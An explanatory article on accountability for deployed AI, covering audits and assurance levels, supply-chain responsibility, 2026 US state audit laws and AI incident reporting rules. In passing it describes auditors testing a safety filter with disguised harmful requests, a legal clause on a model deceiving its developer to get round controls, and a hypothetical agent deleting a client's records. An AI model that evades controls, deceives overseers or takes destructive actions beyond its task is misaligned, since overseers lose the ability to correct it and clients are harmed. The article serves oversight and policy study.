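# Accountability for the risks of deployed AI: audits, incident reporting and liability, and what company case studies show about them

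## What it means to hold someone accountable for a deployed AI system

Accountability for deployed artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the rules and institutions that let outsiders find out what an AI system does in use, judge whether the company behind it behaved acceptably, and make that company answer for harm. Most proposals rely on audits, compulsory incident reporting, and liability in court. Private companies have much of the experience of running these systems, so accountability depends a good deal on how much of that experience lawmakers can use.

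In an ordinary deployment, a travel insurer might buy access to a language model from an AI company, add its own policy documents and instructions, and put the resulting chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions. A customer who needs dental treatment abroad asks whether her policy covers it. The chatbot answers yes, but the policy excludes dental work, and she comes home with a bill she cannot pay.

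The AI company is the developer here, because it built the model. The insurer is the deployer, because it used the system to serve its customers. The customer is both the user, who typed the question, and the affected person, who bears the loss. The user and the affected person can easily be different people. If a call-centre clerk had typed the question and read out the answer, the clerk would be the user and the customer only the affected person. Real arrangements often have more parties. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a customer service chatbot whose model comes from one organisation, runs on the machines of another, and gets its guardrails and specialist knowledge from a client's developers. A firm that builds a bought model into a product in this way is an integrator, a role the insurer filled itself.

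The term "deployer" can refer to different companies in different texts. Under *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a "provider" develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and releases it under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. The insurer would be both. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the integrator the "deployer" and a firm in the insurer's position the "user".

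### An actor, a forum and consequences

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountable" is often loose praise for any organisation that seems open and well run. Writers on AI have adopted Bovens's definition. In *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), the actors include developers, deployers and users, and the forum may be a court, a supervisor or an auditor.

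Each part of the definition rules something out. If the insurer publishes a web page about its chatbot's accuracy, that is transparency but not accountability, because the page is addressed to nobody in particular and nobody can question the insurer about it. If the insurer instead invites a consumer group in and answers all its questions, on condition that the group keeps what it learns to itself, Bovens would still not call this accountability. He thinks the possibility of sanctions separates accountability from "non-committal provision of information", though he acknowledges that some scholars would require only reporting and debate.

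He also uses the softer word "consequences" rather than "sanctions" for the last element. An ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still secure redress, and bad publicity can end a career. The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste, and parliament can then put pressure on the minister. Many AI proposals divide the work in the same way, with one body that investigates and another that can act on the findings.

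Bovens was writing about public bodies, so his ideas need some adapting to apply to companies. A minister owes parliament an account by virtue of the office, but the insurer owes outsiders an account of its chatbot only where a statute, a contract or a lawsuit creates the obligation. The two-party scheme also has no obvious place for the customer with the bill. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party, which needs ways to gain recognition for harms and to seek redress. Without that addition, the insurer could give a regulator a full account, accept a fine and change its chatbot, and the customer would be no better off.

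### What audits, reports and liability each contribute

An audit is a structured check of a company's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard, and it ends in a report to someone who relies on it. An auditor of the insurer's chatbot might ask it several hundred coverage questions, compare the answers with the policy wording, and read past complaints. The auditor may be part of the company or a third party. The result deserves less confidence when the company restricts what the auditor can see, so researchers have proposed grades of assurance. An audit gives the forum information and usually a first judgement, but it generally carries no power to punish.

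In incident reporting, a company that learns its system has caused harm, or in some schemes nearly caused it, tells an authority, which can then investigate, warn other deployers or look for a pattern across many reports. Laws differ on which events count as incidents. The reports provide information from real use, but they depend on somebody in the company noticing the event, connecting it to the AI system and deciding to report it. The insurer, for example, may well treat the dental bill as an ordinary complaint and not report it.

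Liability is one way to impose consequences. The customer can sue, and if a court finds the insurer or the AI company legally responsible, that company must compensate her. Depending on the legal rule, she may have to prove that the company was careless (negligence) or only that its product or activity caused the harm (strict liability). Regulators can also impose consequences, such as a fine or an order to take the system off the market.

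The *AI Accountability Policy Report* (March 2024) from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, arranges these pieces in an "accountability chain". Disclosures, documentation and access to the system make evaluations, audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) possible. The findings then feed liability, regulation and market pressure. In Bovens's terms, the early links inform the forum and the last one exposes the actor to consequences. Drawing on more than 1,440 public comments, the agency says in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) that disclosure alone does not make a company accountable.

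NTIA's *Using Accountability Inputs* (2024) concentrates on information and evaluation. It deals only briefly with the second half of the chain, attribution and consequences, although many commenters had asked for clarity there. The chain is also no longer federal policy. The agency's recommendations built on President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and included compulsory independent evaluation for some high-risk systems and a registry of AI incidents. The Trump administration has since gone in a different direction, as Jeremy Werner noted in a March 2026 update to *National Report Emphasizes Accountability in AI Applications* (2024). The chain is still useful for seeing where an accountability scheme can fail, for example because auditors lack the access they need to find problems or because their findings don't reach anyone with the power to act on them.

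### Checking before harm and answering after it

Bovens uses "accountability" for processes that follow harm, such as lawsuits and investigations, and not for checks made before it, such as pre-release safety tests, certificates and licences. He classes directing conduct in advance, for example through orders or financial incentives, as control, which is a wider category. But he adds that actors anticipate a forum's verdict and adjust their conduct. The prospect of a lawsuit next year can lead the insurer to test its chatbot more thoroughly this year, provided the insurer expects the harm to come to light and expects to pay for it.

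The main accountability mechanisms can operate both before and after harm occurs. An auditor can examine a system before launch or every year afterwards. An incident report is written after a harm, but can help prevent another if somebody acts on it.

Deployment risk is the chance of harm that arises from a system in actual use, including harm that tests before release did not show. Because of this risk, the checking cannot all be done before release, though that would be simpler. Testers examine the system as it is at the time, on the questions they think of. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) gives several reasons why this falls short. Some risks do not show before deployment. Deployers may fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purpose), which can reduce its dangers or make them worse. They may also use it in ways the developer never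 intended. For example, the insurer's chatbot could pass every test on travel policies, and customers could then ask it about pet insurance, or whether a swollen jaw can wait until the flight home.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) point out in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that developers also update the underlying models regularly, and that the companies building on them may lack the visibility or capacity to reassess them. An audit done in March may therefore not describe the system in use in June.

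Harm also depends on the system around the model. Neumann and Singh imagine a company's mental health chatbot for its staff. An employee writes that they are feeling overwhelmed. A database returns the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a therapeutic reply to fit the crisis plan, and the passing remark becomes a workplace mental health case with a formal report on file. Someone testing only the language model could easily find nothing wrong, since it responded sensibly to what it received. The example is invented, so it shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. Reed and colleagues expect more unpredictability from AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal and act on other systems without waiting for approval.

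EU legislators made some allowance for this. The AI Act defines "post-market monitoring", in which providers collect experience from the use of their systems to spot when the systems need correcting.

Testing before release is still useful because money can cover a dental bill but can't undo a death, and a harm large enough to bankrupt the company responsible would leave most victims with nothing. The case for testing first grows stronger as the possible harm becomes more serious and irreversible. NTIA accepted that some systems should stay off the market until someone independent has evaluated them.

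### How responsibility gets lost along the supply chain

Outsiders cannot tell who inside an organisation contributed what to a bad outcome, an old difficulty that Bovens discusses as the problem of many hands. One standard solution is to treat the whole organisation as a single actor and let it assign blame internally. This works when everyone involved belongs to the same organisation, but the people behind the insurer's chatbot belong to at least two.

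There are often far more than two parties behind a deployed AI system. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 makers of large models and searched public documents for their business relationships. From over 13,000 documents they extracted a network of about 9,700 organisations, or roughly 4,500 after dropping those that rarely appeared. The network omits private deals, and its coverage is densest around the large model makers. It includes ties of every kind, even investment and competition, so it does not show how many parties are behind any one product.

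Knowledge about a deployed system is split among the companies in the chain. The developer knows the model's limits and known failures but doesn't know the insurer's customers. The insurer does, but it cannot look inside the model. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the chain beyond which a company cannot see, and they put it one or two steps away. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in a chain can add its own system prompt, a set of standing instructions that shapes the model's answers, but can see only its own. If the developer's prompt calls for a confident tone and the insurer's calls for short answers, the mistaken "yes" may come from the combination, which neither company can read in full.

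Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the company at the end of the supply chain may not know of a risk. A supplier may keep the knowledge confidential, it may not realise that it created the risk, or the risk may arise from the way several parts interact and so appear only in use. A duty to disclose would help with the first problem but do little for the other two, where nobody yet knows of the risk and someone needs to monitor the running system to find it.

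Working habits add to the problem. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers consistently acknowledged possible harms but nearly always thought someone else in the supply chain should deal with them. One engineer, who built translation demonstrations from ready-made components, knew that translations can be biased but considered the client who would deploy the service ultimately responsible. The interviews show how everyone can foresee a harm with nobody taking responsibility for it, though the sample is small and came partly through the researchers' own contacts, so it cannot show how widespread the attitude is.

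Contracts reinforce this arrangement. According to Cobbe and colleagues, large providers typically offer customers take-it-or-leave-it terms, disclaim responsibility for what happens when their services are used, and keep the right to change or withdraw those services at will. The insurer can therefore bear the legal risk of a component it cannot inspect or change.

People disagree about who should be accountable for a deployed system. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told NTIA that regulators should focus on the organisations that operate algorithms, because they make the most important decisions about how algorithms affect society. The case for holding developers accountable is that they know most about the model, and that some faults are easier to fix once at the source than separately in every product. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that reproduces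 sensitive training data. NTIA wanted both to be accountable, with developers passing on information about intended uses and operators reporting back on actual effects. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible and hold the others accountable according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm.

The EU has divided the duties among model providers, system providers and deployers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a company further down the supply chain that substantially modifies a high-risk system counts as its provider. Cobbe and colleagues objected to a similar rule in the draft AI Act because a company that put a bought system to a new purpose would take on training and testing duties it could not fulfil, while the developer, which could, would have none. The separate duties for model providers partly address this objection.

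Shared responsibility is fairer to the companies, but it can be worse for the customer, who may face two firms that each blame the other. The simplest rule for her would make the insurer fully liable to her and let it recover the money from the developer. Whether it could do so would depend heavily on their contract, which the developer probably wrote.

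## Audits: who checks, what they see and how sure they can be

The travel insurer cannot inspect the model behind its chatbot, and the developer is unlikely to open its files to every customer who asks. An auditor could inspect the model and files on behalf of all customers and publish a conclusion they can use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes how this could work for developers of frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems at most a year behind the best. Some of its 48 authors have an interest in the outcome, because more auditing would bring their employers more work. These employers include organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed a standard for insuring AI.

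The proposal leaves out companies that only deploy models, like the insurer. Someone would have to check the insurer's chatbot separately, and that check would be hard to trust if nobody had examined the underlying model.

### Inside or outside auditors, one model or the whole company

When a company's own staff audit it, they know where the records are and can read confidential material without special arrangements. But they work for a company that wants to release its products, so outsiders have little reason to rely on a favourable result. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal auditors independent enough, even when they sit outside the product teams. Outside evaluators are more independent, but at the end of 2025 most of those examining frontier models had no more access than an ordinary customer. Brundage and colleagues propose third-party auditors who are independent of the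 company and can also see its confidential records.

Audits also differ in what they examine. An audit of a model tests what the model can do and how it behaves. An audit of an organisation also covers who approves releases, how the company protects its models from theft, and what other systems it runs. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of everything else. They call this an abstraction error.

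An auditor might establish that a company's main chatbot is well protected but never learn that one large customer has a version with fewer safeguards. The company might connect the chatbot to a new tool the week after the audit. The public service might be secure while the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are stored on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the company's safeguards.

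### The steps of an audit

Suppose a developer claims that no customer can use its model without the filter that blocks help with cyberattacks. The auditor and the developer would first agree in a contract on the audit's scope, meaning the risks and systems it covers. Brundage and colleagues list four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, poor information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The filter claim falls under misuse. The auditor should be free to widen the scope later, because a developer can technically keep its promise while the real problem lies outside a narrow scope.

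Auditors also need a standard, which can come from the law, industry practice or the company's own safety policy. It should state in advance what evidence would be enough. Otherwise the auditor could look at the results and then decide what counts as passing. For the filter, the standard might specify what share of harmful requests may get through and whether "customer" includes a business partner trying out an early version.

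The auditor might then ask for access to the model with the filter on and off, a list of every version the company supplies, and the records of any exceptions. If the company refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

The auditor would disguise harmful requests in various ways to test whether the filter still catches them. It would also check that customers get the version it tested, and ask sales staff and engineers whether anyone had ever switched the filter off for a client. The company should not see the test questions or train on them, because a model that had learned the answers would pass without being any safer.

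The auditor then drafts its findings, with its reasons, reservations and any recommended fixes. The company can then correct factual errors and supply missing evidence. This is reasonable, since an outsider can easily misread internal records, but the company may also use this step to press for gentler wording. Brundage and colleagues would allow comments only at set points, keep a record of them, and send unresolved disputes to arbitration.

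The company's board and, in some cases, a regulator would receive the full report. The public would get a summary, along with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

Finally, a report on the filter holds only for a particular model version and set of safeguards, and it should name them so that readers can tell when it is out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing matters such as management once or twice a year, and new releases and serious incidents as they occur. They also suggest using software to monitor the running system's behaviour continuously.

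### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same favourable conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that a reader can tell how much an auditor examined and how much it took on trust. The table applies them to the filter claim. The auditor's statements are invented but follow the proposal's sample conclusions.

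| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What it could say about the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | One system for a few weeks or months, in several versions and with filters on or off, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells it | "The filter blocked nearly all our requests in the product we tested. The company told us its other products use it too." |
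| AAL-2 (moderate) | The main systems and some of their inner workings for several months, plus safety documents, decision records and staff from several departments | That the areas it sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving it | "The product on sale matches the one we tested. We found no exceptions in the versions and records we sampled." |
| AAL-3 (high) | All models, decisions and relevant staff, continuously for years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | "We see every deployment as it happens. None has lacked the filter in the past two years." |
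| AAL-4 (very high) | All of this, plus tamper-evident records from the hardware and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has found a way round the checks that their designers did not foresee | "The hardware records show no deployment without the filter, even allowing for attempts to hide one." |

The claim covers every customer, but an auditor at AAL-1 has examined only one product. The auditor can find a filter that plainly does not work, but not an exception that the company fails to mention. An auditor at AAL-2 could catch carelessness, such as a safety policy that staff ignore or a company that publishes only its best test results, but someone determined to hide an unfiltered version could probably still do so. Auditors might detect deliberate deception only at the upper two levels.

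Brundage and colleagues nonetheless propose AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI, because it was the best anyone had achieved. They count METR's review of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic as one of the first examples. They roughly estimate that such an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. Some other professions would not call it an audit, but it provides more evidence than a company's word alone.

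Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers, whose systems are the newest and least understood, to aim for AAL-2 soon. At this level, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. They estimate the cost at about $1 million or more. In January 2026, they expected such audits to become possible by the middle of the year, provided companies invested in ways to protect their secrets and auditors agreed on methods.

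AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not achievable. An auditor at these levels has to know that it has seen everything that matters, and has to keep knowing this as the systems change. But small acts can have large effects. An employee can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry model weights out of the building on a USB stick. The records an auditor would need to confirm that nothing was missed are also often the ones the company most needs to protect, a conflict that also arises in arms control.

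Possible solutions include rewards for whistleblowers and "compute accounting", which tracks how a company's chips are used so that a large hidden training run would show up as unexplained chip time. Cryptographic methods could let a company prove a fact about its model without revealing the model. Researchers had tried confidential testing of this general kind only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon, but said both dates were uncertain.

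The levels come from comparisons with financial auditing and arms control, not from trials of AI audits. Auditors with more access would plausibly find more faults, but nobody yet knows how many more an AAL-2 audit would find than an AAL-1 audit, or whether two auditors with the same evidence would agree. Brundage and colleagues want someone to measure agreement between auditors.

### The rules in December 2026

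Illinois has gone furthest. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its annual third-party audit requirement starts only on 1 January 2028. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

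The auditor must assess the company's internal controls and check whether the company has substantially complied with the part of the Act on safety frameworks. That part requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, much as California's SB 53 does. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of model behaviour such as an unsupervised cyberattack.

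The company largely writes the standard for its own audit. It must describe its safeguards and its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the Act does not specify how strict they must be. A company that closely follows a weak framework could therefore receive a better report than one that sometimes breaks a demanding framework.

The Act entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. It sets no assurance level and does not mention testing the models. An auditor might therefore comply by carefully reviewing documents and controls, which would show whether the company follows its procedures but not whether they work.

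Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The company chooses what to redact, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security, and must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that state officials have no explicit right to the full text. The attorney general can sue a company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In Bovens's terms, the Act provides a forum that can impose consequences, but the actor, here the company, decides how much of the auditor's account the forum reads.

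California has begun by regulating auditors, through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove them. The law does not require companies to hire one. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) confirms that the companion bill also became law. It sets up a state registry and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026). The coalition is an advocacy group that testified on the California bills.

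Virginia has so far ordered only a study on licensing AI auditors. Under HB 797, which is in force, a legislative commission must make recommendations. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

Federal law does not require audits. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license auditors and large frontier developers would have to hire them. If Congress passed such a law, Illinois could accept compliance with it in place of its own rules, provided the federal requirements were at least substantially equivalent.

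The White House has relied on a voluntary agreement. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to an accord in September 2026 that contained four commitments and no dates. In early December they added deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The agreement sets no date for the auditors to finish, so a company can meet the December deadline for hiring one by signing a contract.

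### What can go wrong with an audit

The Illinois and California laws both let companies pay their own auditors. Illinois forbids the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and neither state lets payment depend on the result. But in Illinois the company chooses its auditor each year, so an auditor who hopes to be chosen again has a reason to be lenient.

The Transparency Coalition argues that auditors have reputations to protect, and cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. But the risk of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving them, so concern for reputation does not always prevent bad audits. A randomised trial with pollution auditors in India suggests that who pays an auditor affects what it reports.

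Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. Staff moving from an audited company to its auditor would also have to wait. They would also limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Other professions often cap this at 10% or 15% of annual fees, which would be hard to meet with so few frontier developers to audit. They would prefer that auditors' funding not come directly from the audited company, and would make this a condition of AAL-3. In January 2026 they called for progress on such arrangements by the end of the year.

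Auditors also lack settled standards. Illinois requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but half a year before the Act became law, Brundage and colleagues found no detailed criteria for frontier AI that everyone accepted. Precise rules written quickly would soon be out of date, and companies would aim to satisfy them instead of reducing the risk. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the goals of an audit fixed and letting the methods change. An oversight body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their credentials. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron to supervise financial auditors. California's agency will do a small part of this work, with advice from AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

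Giving auditors deeper access puts a developer's secrets at risk. An auditor could leak valuable research or suffer a break-in, and one who serves several developers may carry ideas from one to another. Other industries manage this risk with supervised reading rooms, confidentiality agreements and teams in which each member sees only part of the material. Illinois lets developers insist on review at their own premises and restrict note-taking. Such limits are sensible for model weights, but a company could also use them to make an unwelcome auditor's work slow and difficult.

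Annual audits will not keep up with changes to AI systems. Cobbe and colleagues made this point about model updates in general, and Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose a live certificate that lapses or drops to a lower level when something important changes. This requires agreement on which changes are important, which does not exist yet. An audit of how a company makes decisions should stay accurate for longer than an audit of a model, which is a point in favour of the Illinois approach.

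There are also too few qualified auditors. The work requires expertise in AI, security and sometimes biology or weapons, and many of the people who have it own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly, but let specialists take part if they disclose theirs. They also suggest training academics, letting large professional firms team up with small specialist ones, and accrediting auditors in tiers. Registration like California's could keep out incompetent auditors, but it could also slow the profession's growth.

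Fear of lawsuits may shrink the supply of auditors further. A company could sue over an unfavourable report that hurt its share price, and the damages could be much larger than the auditor's fee. Auditors might turn down the riskiest systems, where their work would be most useful. Brundage and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, which would protect auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised practice. The protection has to be narrow, because broad protection could leave victims with nobody to sue. Developers could provide some of it without legislation by promising not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for honest testing.

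A favourable report can also protect the company when it should not. An early version of SB 813, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that a developer took reasonable care if an approved body had certified its system at the time of the injury. The injured person would have had to prove otherwise, probably without access to the evidence the certifier had seen. Legislators dropped the presumption, and in the final law an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This seems the better rule while audit quality is so uncertain, because a court can give a thorough audit some weight and a three-week test of a different product almost none.

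### Whether to require audits

One argument for compulsory audits is that some companies would not volunteer. If only careful developers pay for audits, they bear a cost that careless rivals avoid, and the public remains exposed to the systems most likely to cause trouble. Customers cannot put enough pressure on some developers, because those developers sell little to businesses or have no product on the market. There is some evidence that outside checks help. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then fixed them. But those testers were public bodies working with the companies' cooperation, so this does not show that private auditors hired under legal compulsion would do as well.

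Supporters of voluntary audits can argue that the law should not require a service that hardly exists. If every large developer needs an audit by a fixed date and there are too few good auditors, someone will sell bad audits. Voluntary audits give the profession time to find out which methods work, while insurers and business customers reward the companies that take part. Brundage and colleagues recommend a middle course, in which governments add to the pressure by buying only audited systems for uses such as health and defence.

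Cost is a weaker argument for leaving audits voluntary, because even a $1 million audit would equal at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that the Illinois Act covers.

In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, questions whether audits will work as their supporters expect. It accepts that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and notice risks that insiders miss. But it is very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and experts disagree about which risks matter most, so even an independent, honest and well-paid auditor may have no good way to assess a system's risks.

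In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), CDT warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The Illinois Act is narrow in a different way. Its audits concern catastrophic risk, so auditors will not have to check whether a chatbot wrongly tells customers that they are insured.

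## Incident reporting: what must be reported, to whom and how fast

Things go wrong between auditors' visits. Suppose a software company runs an AI agent that maintains its clients' databases, including the travel insurer's. The agent misclassifies the insurer's open claims as duplicates and deletes them. A technician notices and restores the records from a backup within the hour.

Whether anyone outside the two companies should hear about this depends on what incident reports are for. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists the EU's aims as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, enabling quick action and building public trust. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that a report meant to explain an incident needs far more detail than one that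 only shows an authority where to look.

### From the first alarm to a shared lesson

Before anyone can report an incident, someone has to notice it. AI companies use several layers of software to detect problems. Fast filters screen what users type and what the system answers, slower classifiers re-examine what the filters flag, and periodic log reviews look for problems the filters missed. People still find many problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. To explain the deleted claims later, the software company would need to keep the instructions the agent received, the commands it ran and the permissions it had at the time.

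The next step is triage, which means separating false alarms from real incidents and deciding how serious each incident is. Monitoring software can produce more alerts than staff can properly check, and AI companies have no common scale of severity. The company should record how many people the event affected, how long it lasted, and who rated its severity and why. It should do this even for events it decides not to report, since otherwise nobody can check whether its threshold for reporting is too high. It should also record when it learned of the incident, because the EU's reporting deadlines run from then.

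A company may have to report an incident to an authority before it knows the cause, so Article 73 of the EU AI Act allows an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one. Under the Commission's template, the first report covers what went wrong, the likely cause, and details that identify the product and its software version. Sidhu and colleagues also propose that companies mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and that authorities number each incident so that later reports can be linked to the first.

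Repairing the agent too quickly can destroy evidence of the fault. Under Article 73, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Investigators need the model version and settings that were running at the time, and records of decisions, such as who allowed the agent to delete live data and what safeguards the company thought it had. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

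Other companies benefit from incident reports only if somebody compares them and passes on what they have in common. National authorities in the EU must immediately tell the Commission about every serious incident, so the Commission could spot the same fault in several countries. To do that, it needs reports with comparable categories and a record of what each company changed and whether the change worked.

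### What counts as an incident

The table compares three laws with the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Other reporting proposals have borrowed the OECD's wording.

| Source | What counts (shortened) | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: "serious incident" | An incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Providers of high-risk systems, to a national authority or in some cases the EU's AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" (roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries);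 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise | Applicable since 2 August 2026, but possibly without effect until December 2027 |
| California's SB 53: "critical safety incident" | Access to or theft of model weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; or a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so materially increases catastrophic risk | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
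| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same as SB 53 | Frontier developers, to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| OECD: "AI incident" | An event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | No reporting duty | None | A definition, not a law |

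The deletion of the claims records would probably not count as a serious incident under the EU AI Act. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and a database tool is unlikely to be one. Even if it were, losing access to the records for an hour is hardly serious harm to property, and the loss was reversible. The best argument for reporting it would be that by losing personal data, even briefly, the company had breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right.

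SB 53 places no duty on the software company unless it is also a frontier developer. The developer of the underlying model would have nothing to report either, because nobody was hurt and the event did not involve catastrophic risk. This would be true even if the agent had hidden the deletion from the technician, because the deception clause covers only models that deceive their own developer. The result is the same in New York, because the amended RAISE Act uses California's definition. An earlier version of the act tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

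The event could count as an incident under the OECD definition. The definition requires harm to property but does not require the harm to be serious, and the insurer may have lost some working time. If there was no harm, the OECD would call the event an "AI hazard", something that could plausibly have led to an incident.

Now suppose the agent had deleted a hospital's records, and a patient died after a doctor prescribed a drug without seeing her allergies. If the system were high-risk, its provider would have to report the death within ten days. The fault in the agent could be the same as before, but this time someone needed the records during that hour.

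This is the main argument for reporting near misses. If the software company keeps quiet, other firms using the same agent will not know to check their backups, and the developer may never learn of the fault. An authority that hears only about the deaths also cannot tell how often the agent deletes records or which safeguards usually prevent harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely used equivalent. SB 53's deception clause is an exception because it can require a report before anyone is harmed, but it covers a very narrow kind of near miss.

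### Which duties are in force

SB 53 and a separate EU duty both clearly bind companies in December 2026. The EU duty falls on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, has required these developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident that year involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future ones may not be. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

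The timing of Article 73 is less clear. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product safety laws, such as medical devices. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, does not postpone Article 73. But it does postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and Article 73 applies only to providers of those systems.

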